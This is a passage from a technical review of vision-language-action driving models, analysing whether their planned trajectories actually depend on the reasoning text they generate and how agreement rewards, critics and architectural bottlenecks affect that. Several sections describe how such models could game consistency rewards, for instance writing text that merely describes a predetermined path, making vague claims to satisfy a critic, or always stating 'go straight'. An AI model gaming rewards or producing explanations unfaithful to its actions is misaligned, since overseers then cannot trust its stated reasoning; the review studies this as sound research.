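The objection applies much less well to AutoVLA and ORION. A model that correctly ignores a false sentence and relies on its images should also rely on them when the text is deleted, so deletion should have little effect. But for these two models, deletion had a larger effect than almost any change of meaning. Correctly ignoring false text also can't explain why ORION speeds up when its text mentions a pedestrian.

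### Testing with the model's own texts

One way around the problem is to leave the text true to the model and vary its influence. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, did this with Alpamayo-1.5. At each step from noise to path, they had the action expert predict a direction twice, once with the text in its cache ($v_{\text{with}}$) and once without ($v_{\text{without}}$), and combined the two:

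$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}}).$$

At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary model, at $w = 0$ the text has no influence, and above 1 it has more than usual. If the expert ignored the text, the two directions would be equal and $w$ would make no difference. In AlpaSim it did:

| Weight on the text | Open-loop error score | Closed-loop scenes passed (of 300) | At-fault collisions |
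|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 252 | 13 |

The closed-loop differences are small enough to be due to chance, with only one run per scene. The open-loop error is about 10% lower at half weight than at full weight, and on a set of difficult Waymo scenes, doubling the weight lowered the score from 8.24 to 7.97. So the model's own text affects its path even when nobody has inserted false text. In one example, the text prescribed a lane change that wasn't possible on that road, and the unmodified model left the recorded path to follow it. Seo and Joa also trained a controller that chooses the weight at each step. It passed 262 scenes, which suggests that the text should get more weight in some scenes than in others.

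Removing or amplifying a text still doesn't separate its meaning from its mere presence, as AutoVLA's reaction to deletion shows. To do that without false sentences, a researcher could build on the repeated sampling described earlier: let the model write many texts for the same frames, label the manoeuvre $m(z)$ that each one names, and compute a path from each with the same starting noise. For each scene, the quantity to report would be

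$$E(o) = \overline{D}\bigl[m(z_i) \neq m(z_j)\bigr] - \overline{D}\bigl[m(z_i) = m(z_j)\bigr],$$

the average distance between paths whose texts name different manoeuvres, minus the average distance between paths whose texts name the same one in different words. The second term does the job of the paraphrase. The researcher would also check that the paths differ in the stated direction.

In the truck scene, such texts might be "nudge right" and "stop behind the truck". Both are plausible outputs of the model given the images, so a good driver would have no strong reason to reject either. If the trajectory follows these texts but not the false ones, the model is weighing its text against the camera images. If the trajectory doesn't follow these texts either, good judgement can't explain why the model ignores its text.

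Nguyen and colleagues came close to this test with ORION when they reused a text the model had written elsewhere on the route, and they got their answer from the shuffled words. The test needs sampled texts that name different manoeuvres. These should be easy to find for Alpamayo-1.5, since Nguyen and colleagues also saw Alpamayo's texts switch between a left and a right turn from one planning step to the next. Where every sample names the same manoeuvre, there is nothing to compare, and a researcher who wants to know what effect the text has there must go back to inserting sentences the model would not have written.

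## Rewarding agreement between text and action

Developers can train a model's text and path to match, instead of testing a finished model with altered sentences. *Alpamayo-R1* states that supervised fine-tuning doesn't enforce a match, so NVIDIA added a reward for agreement in a later reinforcement learning stage. Other developers have since used variants of this reward. These rewards raise agreement, but it is much less clear that they make the path depend on the text, because a model can also earn them in other ways.

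### The three parts of Alpamayo-R1's reward

For every sampled output, a program converts the trajectory into meta-actions on two axes, speed and steering. It parses the text for the intended manoeuvre and compares it with the meta-actions using fixed rules. The reward is 1 if they match on both axes and 0 otherwise. For the sentence about the truck, a path that steers right and then straightens out matches on steering, but one that steers left does not.

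The reward is also 0 if the program finds no decision from its closed list in the text. A model can therefore raise its score by phrasing its decisions the way the training labels do, without changing any path. The rules also ignore the stated cause, so "nudge right due to the stopped truck" and "nudge right due to the wet road" earn the same reward if the path is the same.

The cause given in the text affects only a separate reward for reasoning quality. A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference trace from the Chain of Causation dataset and the latest camera images. A 5 means that the behaviour and the causal reasoning fully match the reference, and a 0 means that they are unrelated or opposite to it.

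The remaining part depends on the path alone. With $x$ for the predicted path, $x^\star$ for the human driver's, $J$ for jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and positive weights $\lambda$, it amounts to

$$r_{\text{traj}} = -\lambda_{\text{L2}} \lVert x - x^\star \rVert^2 - \lambda_{\text{coll}}\, \mathbb{1}[\text{collision}] - \lambda_{\text{jerk}}\, J(x).$$

Sampling and grading outputs for the whole training set would take too much compute, so NVIDIA picks scenes where the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs differ most from those implied by the rewards, and adds a similar number of random scenes.

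### Better text, worse agreement

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a model with half a billion parameters. The figures are for the most likely of six sampled outputs.

| Training | ADE (m) | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and agreement | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
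| + reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The row with the reasoning reward alone is the most informative about causation. The text improved a great deal, but agreement fell and the trajectory error rose slightly. If the path had followed the text, better decisions in the text should have produced better paths. Some of the higher grade may come from better-stated causes, which could improve without changing the path. But the fall in agreement suggests that the stated decisions also changed, and that the paths often did not change with them.

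Adding the agreement reward raised agreement to 0.85 and cut the error to 1.92 metres, while the reasoning grade stayed at 4.5, so much of the change in this run was probably in the path. NVIDIA's two published examples are consistent with this. In one, the text describes stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating. The model's path before reinforcement learning stops halfway and never resumes, while the path after it completes the sequence. In the other, the text describes keeping to the lane behind another vehicle, and only the path after reinforcement learning does so.

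However, the paths could have improved in this way even if the trajectory generator ignored the text. The reasoning reward is highest when the text names the human driver's decision, and the agreement reward is highest when the path matches the text, so together they favour paths that carry out the human driver's decision. A generator that gets better at predicting that decision from the images alone receives the same reward.

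NVIDIA used the same rules to reward agreement and to measure it, and doesn't report how many of the original zero scores came from text that the program couldn't parse. Each row appears to be a single training run, and no run used the agreement reward alone. The advertised improvements of 45% for reasoning and 37% for agreement come from the run without the safety reward. With all the rewards, they are 42% and 34%. Close encounters fell substantially only when NVIDIA rewarded safety directly, so agreement didn't visibly improve safety.

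### How a mismatch can disappear

The reward depends only on whether the two outputs match, so training can remove a mismatch by changing either one. A toy calculation, which none of the papers makes, shows what decides the outcome. In one truck scene, let the model write "nudge right" with probability $p$ and "nudge left" otherwise. Let $q_R$ be the probability that the path goes right after the text "nudge right", and $q_L$ the probability that it goes right after "nudge left". The expected agreement is

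$$A = p\,q_R + (1 - p)(1 - q_L).$$

The gap $q_R - q_L$ measures how much the path depends on the text's content, and is zero if the text has no effect on the path. Training can raise $A$ by changing $p$, raising $q_R$, or lowering $q_L$.

Suppose the car goes right 90% of the time whatever the text, but the text reads "nudge right" only 30% of the time and "nudge left" otherwise. Agreement $A$ is then 34%. If training uses gradient ascent on $A$ to adjust the log-odds of writing "nudge right" and of going right after each text, the text changes fastest. By the time it reads "nudge right" in 95% of samples, agreement has reached about 94%, but the car still goes right about 77% of the time when a researcher inserts "nudge left". The model has mostly learned to write text that describes the path. Further training does little to change this, because the model now hardly ever writes "nudge left"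 in this scene and so gets little training on following it.

Now suppose the text reads "nudge right" 90% of the time and the path goes right only 30% of the time. Then $q_R$ rises fastest while $q_L$ stays low, so the path comes to depend on the text. This assumes the network can adjust the two separately. In practice, the same weights produce both, so learning to go right after "nudge right" may also make the car go right after "nudge left".

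The same agreement reward can therefore train the model either to act on its text or to write text that describes an action it would have taken anyway. The result depends largely on which output was less certain before training, but also on the other rewards. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the reasoning reward keeps the text close to the human driver's decision, so more of the agreement comes from changes to the path.

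Chembu and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which the text adapts to the path. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on their causal questions than a general model with the same language backbone, and they suggest that the agreement reward is a probable cause. They think it penalises text that departs from the usual explanations of typical motion, even when the text is right about an unusual scene. This mechanism is plausible, but the gap could also come from NVIDIA's other changes to the backbone, including fine-tuning on millions of traces. NVIDIA's small model also kept its reasoning grade of 4.5 when NVIDIA added the agreement reward, although that grade measures something narrower than the benchmark does.

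### Agreement as the only reward

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the other rewards and studies roadworks, where cones and barriers replace the lane markings that a model normally relies on. Its eight-billion-parameter model writes a reason, then one of five steering meta-actions, then 15 waypoints covering six seconds, given as pixel positions in the camera image.

To find out which way a path turns, they take the direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ of each step between waypoints and compute

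$$\bar{\kappa} = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\mathbf{v}_i \times \mathbf{v}_{i+1}}{\lvert \mathbf{v}_i \rvert\, \lvert \mathbf{v}_{i+1} \rvert}\right),$$

which is the average sine of the angle between one step and the next. An absolute value below 0.03 counts as going straight, 0.03 to 0.08 as steering, and anything higher as sharp steering. The output earns 1 if this matches the stated meta-action, 0.5 if only the sharpness differs, and 0 otherwise. A malformed output earns nothing. The reward has no term for closeness to the human path, and training applies no penalty for drifting away from the SFT model.

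| Measure | After SFT | After the agreement reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80.2% | 100.0% |
| ADE, first 2 seconds (pixels) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| ADE, first 4 seconds (pixels) | 3.52 | 3.64 |
| ADE, all 6 seconds (pixels) | 11.01 | 10.68 |
| FDE (pixels) | 38.35 | 35.87 |
| Paths that hit an obstacle | 11.49% | 7.03% |

The path got slightly worse near the car and better farther away. The six-second error and the collision rate also fell with three other sets of training labels, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is hard to convert into metres because a pixel far up the road covers much more ground than one just ahead of the car, and the test was open-loop.

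Changing only the meta-actions would have left the errors the same, so the reward must have changed at least some of the paths. But rewarding agreement can improve a path that never uses the text. Suppose the model generates the text and the path independently from the images, and the text gives the correct side 90% of the time and the path 80%. Both are right in 72% of outputs and both are wrong in 2%, so when they agree, they are correct 97% of the time. Rewarding agreement therefore pushes both toward the correct side. In scenes where both are wrong more often than right, the same reward makes errors more likely.

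A model can also reach perfect agreement without driving well. One that always writes "go straight" and draws a nearly straight line scores 100%. Before reinforcement learning, the most common mismatch was a straight path with text that declared a turn, and either changing the text to "go straight" or bending the path would fix it. Jiang and colleagues show the breakdown of meta-actions only for the model before this training, so we can't tell how often each happened. The lower collision rate makes it unlikely that the model switched to "go straight" everywhere. The reward uses only the meta-action, so the sentence about cones that precedes it could be wrong without affecting the score.

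### Choosing which output has to change

*DriveMA* (2026) deals with this ambiguity by applying different rewards to different tokens. The model predicts a meta-action in one turn and a trajectory in the next. The reward for matching the expert's meta-action updates only the meta-action tokens, while the rewards for trajectory quality and agreement update only the trajectory tokens. The agreement reward therefore can't remove a mismatch by training the model to state a different manoeuvre.

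This makes content dependence more likely but doesn't guarantee it. When the meta-action is correct, a path that follows the images earns the agreement reward as easily as one that follows the meta-action. When the model samples a wrong meta-action, the two paths differ. The agreement reward then favours the path that follows the meta-action, while the reward for trajectory quality favours the human driver's path. How closely the trained model follows a wrong meta-action should depend on the relative weight of these rewards and on how often training includes such cases.

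*STEER* (November 2026) uses a binary reward closer to NVIDIA's. Its model can answer directly or reason first, and when it reasons, it gets a reward if the decision in its text is consistent with the trajectory. A separate planning reward measures the quality of the path. *Commit2Drive*, from the same month, points out that rewards of this type only encourage consistency, and that guarantees come mainly from rule-based software outside the model.

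### A critic for five links

Foutter and colleagues argue that checking whether the stated manoeuvre matches the path is too weak a test, because the rest of the text can still misdescribe the scene or contradict itself. They first compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Sideways trajectory error fell most reliably where the newer text was better, but it also fell where both texts misdescribed the scene and where the older text was better.

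They call the link between text quality and driving inconclusive, which is fair because splitting 200 scenes among six categories leaves an average of about 33 in each. This kind of comparison also can't show whether the path depends on the text. A model could follow its text closely and still improve mainly by steering more accurately within the manoeuvre named in the text.

Their alternative reward comes from the critic Pinocchio, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates consistency along the five links described earlier, from scene and description to justification and trajectory. It was trained on 40,000 examples in four equal groups: annotations of recorded drives, a driving model's own outputs, outputs with one part swapped in from another scene, and outputs in which Google's Gemini had inserted a contradiction. Gemini also labelled every link as consistent or inconsistent.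 On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

On 250 examples held back from training, Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87% (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases). It was most accurate at judging whether the meta-action fits the justification (94%) and least accurate at judging whether the justification fits the scene description (78%). For the second of these, Gemini's labelling instructions were to check the justification against the camera image and ignore the description. Gemini could therefore label a justification consistent even if it didn't follow from the description written before it.

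Gemini's instructions also count a vague justification as consistent with any trajectory if it makes no specific claim about the car's motion. A model could exploit this by making fewer specific claims. NVIDIA's rules, by contrast, give unrecognisable decisions a zero.

The full reward subtracts the trajectory error in metres and adds the logarithm of Pinocchio's estimated probability of consistency for each link, along with a term for correct formatting:

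$$r = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log P_e + r_{\text{format}}.$$

If all five links have a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one drops to 0.05, the sum falls to −3.42. A single broken link lowers the reward as much as 2.9 metres of average trajectory error would, so the model can't easily compensate for it with good driving or with the other four links.

### Pinocchio against rival rewards

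Foutter and colleagues trained one planner with this reward and four others with alternative rewards, all starting from the same SFT model. The ADE reward uses only trajectory error. VLM-Judge uses a language model to grade the output against a reference, much like NVIDIA's reasoning reward. ADE-Reason gives higher scores to text that makes the model's own path more probable than it would be without text.

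ADE-Swap is the only one that directly targets the effect of changing what the text says. It replaces the model's text $z$ with $K = 5$ texts $\tilde{z}_k$ that name other manoeuvres, and measures how much less probable the model's path $a$ becomes:

$$r_{\text{swap}} = \tanh\left(10\left[p(a \mid o, z) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(a \mid o, \tilde{z}_k)\right]\right).$$

Here $p$ is an average probability per waypoint. If the path does not depend on the text, the difference is zero and so is the reward. The table gives results on about 20,000 German driving scenarios after training on American ones.

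| Training | ADE (m) | All five links consistent | Trajectory fits meta-action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 60.1% |
| ADE | 4.17 | 43.4% | 73.6% |
| VLM-Judge | 4.28 | 57.5% | 78.3% |
| ADE-Reason | 5.55 | 25.0% | 51.6% |
| ADE-Swap | 4.20 | 43.9% | 73.4% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 82.5% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent outputs, 18 percentage points ahead of the reward for accuracy alone, but with about 16 centimetres more trajectory error. Its lead over VLM-Judge is only 3.9 points, and 2.4 on American scenarios. Part of that lead may come from the choice of judge, because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final outputs. A planner that had learned patterns specific to Gemini's labels would score well. VLM-Judge uses a different model that was not trained on Gemini's labels.

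The row for ADE supports the common-cause explanation of agreement. Rewarding accuracy alone closed almost half of the gap in agreement between the SFT model and Pinocchio. If both outputs approximate what a human driver would do in the scene, a more accurate path will match a reasonable text more often. Unless the comparison includes a model trained for accuracy alone, researchers could mistake a rise in agreement for the effect of an agreement reward.

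VLM-Judge also raised the match between trajectory and meta-action, whereas NVIDIA's reasoning reward on its own lowered agreement. One likely reason is that VLM-Judge receives the predicted and recorded waypoints along with the text, while NVIDIA's grader receives the text and images but no trajectory. An output can therefore get NVIDIA's maximum reasoning reward with any trajectory.

ADE-Reason did worse than the SFT model on consistency. Its reward formula sums the differences in log-probability over all 24 waypoints, multiplies the sum by ten and applies tanh, so a total difference of 0.3 already gives 0.995 out of 1. The reward may therefore have carried little information beyond whether the text helped at all. A text can also make a path more predictable without describing it, as ORION's response to repeated nonsense words illustrates.

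ADE-Swap ended up almost identical to ADE on every measure in the table. The reward may have failed to make the path depend on the text, or it may have succeeded in a way that consistency scores can't detect, just as they couldn't distinguish the two policies behind the truck. The formula also accepts any change that makes the original path less probable, even if the path doesn't change in the direction the text implies. Foutter and colleagues didn't edit the trained planners' text and measure how their paths moved, so we can't tell whether the reward worked. The same test is missing for Pinocchio, so we don't know whether its more consistent planner also responds more to its text.

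### Hazards in 66 edited scenes

Foutter and colleagues tested the planners on rare events by using an image model to add a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 German scenes. Gemini judged whether the text responded appropriately to the hazard, whether the path did, and whether the two were causally consistent with each other and with the hazard. The table converts the paper's percentages into scene counts, out of 66 for the first three planners and apparently 65 for Alpamayo-1.5.

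| Planner | Text responds | Path responds | Consistent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| VLM-Judge | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| ADE | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The paper reports the last column as 7.6% for Pinocchio and 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is five scenes versus three, which is far too small to support a ranking. The difference in path responses is larger, with 21 scenes for Pinocchio and 10 for Alpamayo-1.5. However, Alpamayo-1.5 normally takes four frames from each of four cameras, and the hazard was added to a forward-facing frame, so Alpamayo-1.5 may have had less evidence of it.

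If Pinocchio's 12 text responses and 21 path responses were unrelated, they would coincide in about four scenes by chance. The overall judgement is stricter than simple coincidence, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but five consistent scenes out of 66 is little evidence that the path responded through the text, which editing the image couldn't establish anyway.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They treat the hazard results as evidence only of the direction of an effect because none of the planners had been trained on AI-generated images. They also repeat that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, and note that Gemini's errors carry over into the reward and that none of their tests was closed-loop.

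### Alpamayo with and without reinforcement learning

Of the studies here, only Manalu and colleagues measured how far edited text moves the path in models with and without reinforcement learning. The three edits that change the meaning moved the path an average of 0.22 metres in Alpamayo-R1, which had only supervised fine-tuning, and 0.57 metres in Alpamayo-1.5, which also had reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues also found smaller shifts in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5.

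Reinforcement learning may therefore have increased content dependence. It can't have created all of that dependence, since a rewritten decision already moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 0.48 metres. The largest increases were for swapped and negated text.

The agreement figures don't fit the same explanation. A reward for agreement should raise agreement first, but the share of paths that ended on the stated side was slightly lower for Alpamayo-1.5 (46%) than for Alpamayo-R1 (49%). Road bends make this measure unreliable, so these figures don't show that the reward failed. Still, the data that suggest an indirect effect of the reward don't show the expected direct effect.

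The two models also differ in more than reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-1.5 has a newer language backbone and a larger set of reasoning traces. According to NVIDIA's announcement, it also supports text-guided planning, in which a typed command such as "turn left in 200m" steers the trajectory. This feature alone could explain the result, because learning to follow such commands would train the action expert to respond to manoeuvre words in its input. Supervised examples would be enough to teach this without reinforcement learning.

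The seventeen public datasets added for Alpamayo-1.5, including DriveLM and LingoQA, could have had a similar effect. Many of them pair driving scenes with language. NVIDIA's model card also doesn't specify which rewards the company used. It refers to the *Alpamayo-R1* paper, so the agreement reward was probably among them, but its weight and effect on the action expert are unknown.

Foutter and colleagues already had Alpamayo outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. Comparing how those two checkpoints respond to edited text would remove many of these differences. Outside researchers could also use NVIDIA's published training scripts, which accept custom rewards, to train two copies of Alpamayo 1 that differ only in whether the reward includes the agreement term. If the copy trained with that term responded more to edited text, in the direction the text describes, the agreement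 term would be the cause.

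## Training and designs that make the trajectory depend on the text

A model can receive a reward for agreement between its text and its trajectory without using the text. ADE-Swap rewarded dependence on the text directly, but brought no visible improvement over a reward for accuracy. Other researchers have changed the training data, or what the trajectory generator receives, so that the images alone are no longer enough to produce the right trajectory.

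### One image, several instructions

Renz and colleagues changed the training data so that the trajectory depends on the instruction. Their one-billion-parameter model, SimLingo, drives in the CARLA simulator and accepts typed instructions. In ordinary recordings, each image comes with only the path the driver took, so a network can often predict the path without using the instruction. In the training task they call Action Dreaming, the same image appears with several instructions, each with its own trajectory. For a car behind the truck, the instructions might be "move to the left lane", "slow down" and "drive into the truck". A network that ignores the words can only output a compromise between the three paths, which is wrong for all of them.

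Renz and colleagues computed these alternative trajectories without driving them in the simulator. A rule-based program called PDM-lite, which has access to the simulator's internal data, drove the original routes and produced 3.1 million samples, including the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles. To compute each alternative, Renz and colleagues had the other road users repeat their recorded movements and used a simple model of a steered car to calculate where the new controls would take it.

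| Instruction | How the matching trajectory is made |
|---|---|
| Faster | recorded steering, with the accelerator at a random setting above half |
| Slower | recorded steering, with the accelerator released and the brake on |
| Target speed | recorded route, at a random speed from 0 to 35 metres per second |
| Lane change | route shifted to another lane, a parking lane or the pavement |
| Object | route bent toward a nearby object, at a speed that reaches it |

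A collision check marks each invented alternative trajectory as safe or unsafe. The prompt also contains a Dreamer flag. When the flag is on, the model should output the requested path even if the instruction is to crash, since nobody will execute that path. When it is off, the model should reject unsafe instructions. Half of the training samples use these trajectories, split evenly between the two settings.

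Renz and colleagues tested SimLingo in a town that the Action Dreaming training data didn't include. It followed 73% of the instructions, compared with 28% for a version trained only on the simulator's standard commands. Some of the rules for success are lenient. A lane change counts if the path ends closer to the requested end point than to the expert's, so with lanes 3.5 metres apart, a path that ends just past the line between them passes. But no path can count as both speeding up and slowing down, so a model that ignored its instructions could not do well across all of them. The 73% is therefore good evidence that SimLingo's path depends on the content of the instruction.

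Completing an instruction is much harder. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran driving models twice from the same starting point with two feasible but incompatible instructions, such as turning left and going straight. SimLingo completed 30 of 384 runs and both instructions in 2 of 192 pairs.

SimLingo may still have responded to the words in the other 190. The tasks included parking in a named bay and visiting two places in order, neither of which is among the Action Dreaming instructions, and any collision counted as a failure. Under looser criteria, SimLingo satisfied both instructions in 36% of pairs. At one junction, it met the looser criterion for a left turn under all three wordings, but two of the three runs failed on safety. The test also converted instructions into local goals for SimLingo, so part of the result may reflect that conversion.

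### From the passenger's words to the model's own

By default, SimLingo also generates its own commentary, then computes the path in one further pass that can attend to it. The training labels for the commentary are unusually good because they give the actual cause of the expert's speed. The expert, PDM-lite, sets its speed with a formula that depends on the object ahead, so Renz and colleagues could look up which object, such as a red SUV, made it slow down.

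However, these labels accompany only the expert's own trajectories, not the invented ones, so training does little to make the network use the commentary, even though it is accurate. SimLingo's driving score was 85.07 ± 0.95 with commentary and 84.41 ± 1.76 without it, a difference that Renz and colleagues don't consider statistically significant. A version trained without any language tasks scored 84.67 ± 1.52.

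Action Dreaming therefore trains the network to follow text in one particular place, after the Dreamer flag. The network may or may not also learn to follow the commentary it generates itself, and Renz and colleagues report no test in which they edited that commentary.

Two of Alpamayo 1.5's runs in *Language2Drive* show that the model's path can match its own text while violating the passenger's instruction, or follow the instruction while contradicting the text. In the first run, the passenger told the model to stay behind a slow truck, but it wrote that it was completing a pass and overtook the truck. In the second, the passenger told it to keep to its current lane, and it did so while writing about changing lanes. *Language2Drive* presents these runs as selected illustrations and doesn't report how often either mismatch occurs.

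*DriveMA*'s path depends heavily on the model's own meta-action, as the figures below show. Yet when You and colleagues gave it passenger instructions on recorded Waymo scenes, it satisfied 38% of the individual instructions but both instructions in a pair only 1.2% of the time. Its training tasks teach it to carry out a meta-action, not a passenger's request. A model's path seems to depend only on the kinds of text that mattered during training, so it would be unwise to expect obedience to a passenger to make the model's reasoning causal.

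SimLingo's method could be extended to cover commentary as well as instructions. The same offline simulation could produce two training examples with the same image. In one, a commentary such as "go around the truck on the left" would come before a path to the left. In the other, a commentary about waiting would come before a path that stops. The network would then depend on its commentary to predict the right path as much as it now depends on the instruction.

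### Drafting a plan and revising it

*Counterfactual VLA* gives the model's own text more to do. The model, from NVIDIA and two universities, has three billion parameters and first writes a plan for the next 6.4 seconds. The plan has separate lines for speed, turning and lane, each divided into timed intervals, for example "keep speed" for two seconds and then "decelerate". The next word determines what follows. After "Action", the model outputs the trajectory. After "Thinking", it writes a short paragraph about what is wrong with the plan, then a corrected plan, and only then the trajectory:

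$$\text{plan} \to \text{reasoning about its outcome} \to \text{revised plan} \to \text{trajectory}.$$

In one published example, the paragraph mentions a crossing pedestrian, and the revised plan is to slow down and wait.

To collect training data for the revisions, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model on each scene twice, once with its own plan and once with the plan that matched the human driver's path. They kept scenes where the plan was limiting the model's accuracy, meaning that the best of six paths was more than half a metre off with the model's own plan and improved with the correct one. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then received both plans and explained in at most 80 words why the first was worse, with instructions not to reveal that it knew the better one. This produced about 200,000 examples. Training skips the loss on the faulty first plan so that the model doesn't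 learn to write faulty plans.

The table shows errors in metres, without route information. The first column gives the error of the best of six sampled paths, and the second gives the average error of all six.

| Version | Best path (minADE) | Average path |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Plan only, with extra training on the selected scenes | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Counterfactual VLA, revision switched off | 0.790 | 1.489 |
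| Counterfactual VLA, model decides when to revise | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Counterfactual VLA, always revises | 0.932 | 2.114 |
| Plan only, correct plan filled in | 0.483 | 0.997 |

The full model is 9% more accurate than the plan-only version on the best path, and 1.9% of its paths collide with another road user's recorded movement, compared with 2.2% for the plan-only version. But about two thirds of the accuracy gain remains when revision is switched off. Training on the same difficult scenes without reasoning text gives nearly the same result, so that part of the gain probably comes from the choice of scenes. Revision during driving accounts for the rest of the gain, 2.5 centimetres, but makes the average path worse. A second round of data collection reduced the average error to 1.503 metres, while the share of outputs with a revision fell from 15% to 8%.

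The last row is the best evidence that the path depends on the plan. When the researchers kept the same images and replaced only the text, the error fell by over 40%. Unlike Manalu and colleagues' edits, this one inserted a true statement, so a good driving model would not need to ignore it.

It is less clear that the reasoning paragraph determines the revision. Every training example with such a paragraph also contains a faulty first plan, so the model may have learned to change the plan after "Thinking". One result fits this explanation. When the model had to revise every plan, the overlap between its plans and the human drivers' fell from 0.91 to 0.86, and the paths got worse too. To test whether the reasoning matters, the researchers could replace the paragraph with one that criticises a different part of the plan and check which part the model then revises.

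### Restricting what the trajectory generator receives

A designer can also make the text necessary by withholding information from the trajectory generator. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SteerVLA*, use two separate networks. The first receives the front camera image, recent speeds and headings, and the route command, such as "turn left at the next intersection". It writes a reasoning trace $c$ and a meta-action $m$. The second receives the image, the car's motion and the meta-action, and outputs the path:

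$$(c, m) \sim \pi_{\text{high}}(c, m \mid o, \ell), \qquad a \sim \pi_{\text{low}}(a \mid o, m).$$

The second formula omits the route command $\ell$. At a junction with three open roads, the image doesn't show which one leads to the destination, so the second network has to get the direction from the meta-action. The reasoning trace can affect the path only by changing the meta-action. The second network receives words instead of the first network's hidden states, so it can't recover a decision that the first network represented internally but didn't write down.

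The restriction is only partial. When the car is behind the stopped truck, the second network receives a camera image showing the truck and can steer around it regardless of the meta-action. The design forces the trajectory to depend on the text for the route but only encourages that dependence for obstacles.

On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated scenarios, SteerVLA scored 88.81 with SimLingo's original meta-actions and 90.71 with more detailed meta-actions and reasoning traces. Gao and colleagues compare this with 85.94 for SimLingo, but Renz and colleagues report that figure for a version without language and 85.07 for SimLingo itself. A second network also adds capacity, so the gain may not come from the restriction. One plan took 2.51 seconds to compute, a delay that is workable only because the simulator pauses until the plan is ready.

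You et al. tested a much stricter bottleneck. They kept Senna's language model but replaced its separate learned planner with a fixed program that converts a stated speed and direction into a trajectory. If the program uses nothing else from the scene, the text fully mediates the trajectory by construction. The system advanced further along the reference routes than any of the six main models in the comparison. It completed 12% of individual instructions but no pairs. Evidently, making the trajectory depend on the text does not ensure that the text matches the passenger's instructions.

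A short text also leaves out a lot of detail. *Counterfactual VLA*'s vocabulary has words for turns and lane changes but none for moving over within a lane. The plan for nudging around the truck could therefore be "keep lane", the same as the plan for driving into it, and a generator that received only those words could not distinguish the two maneuvers.

More detailed text helps only if the model can predict it correctly. In DriveMA's training data, a single speed label for a whole five-second path takes one of four values and carries 1.76 bits of information on average. Using one label per second gives 221 observed combinations and raises the average to 5.10 bits. The finer labels produced better paths when the researchers supplied the correct ones, but not when the model had to predict them.

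They also compared short meta-actions with written reasoning. The table gives the final displacement error at five seconds, in metres, for two model sizes.

| Text before the path | 2 billion, own text | 2 billion, correct text | 9 billion, own text | 9 billion, correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.02 | – | 3.62 | – |
| Structured reasoning | 3.88 | 2.48 | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Meta-action | 3.62 | 2.47 | 3.49 | 2.38 |

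Giving the smaller model the correct meta-action instead of the one it writes itself reduces its error by 1.15 metres, so its path depends strongly on a text of only a few words. For the larger model, correct reasoning reduces error by nine centimetres more than a correct meta-action does, but this advantage disappears when the model writes the reasoning itself. Even with correct text, more than two metres of error remain, some of it from geometry or timing that the words don't specify.

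### The cost of a false sentence

If correct text improves a model's path, incorrect text will usually make it worse. *Counterfactual VLA* documents two such failures. In one, the car had a reasonable plan to stay in its lane on a straight road. The model then generated reasoning that described the left lane as less congested, and it added a lane change to the revised plan. The path drifted left, while the human driver had stayed in lane. In the other, the car was waiting for a vehicle that had cut in ahead, but the generated reasoning gave a red light as the cause. The revised plan kept the car stationary for the full 6.4 seconds, while the human driver had moved off after about 4.5 seconds.

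The earlier comparison of two policies behind the truck left out scenes where the text is right and the images alone would mislead. Adding them shows when stronger dependence is worth the risk. Suppose the images alone would lead to the right manoeuvre and the text to the wrong one in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of scenes, and the reverse holds in a fraction $\eta$. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that the path follows the text when the two conflict. Leaving aside scenes where both are wrong,

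$$\text{errors} = \varepsilon\lambda + \eta(1 - \lambda), \qquad \text{mismatches} = (\varepsilon + \eta)(1 - \lambda).$$

Raising $\lambda$ always reduces mismatches between text and path, but it reduces errors only if $\eta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and $\eta$ is 1%, going from no dependence to complete dependence lowers mismatches from 6% to zero but raises errors from 1% to 5%.

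The model writes its text from the same images, so $\eta$ should exceed $\varepsilon$ mainly where step-by-step reasoning helps. This supports letting the model reason only in difficult scenes, as *Counterfactual VLA* does. It also means improving the text matters more than forcing the car to follow it.

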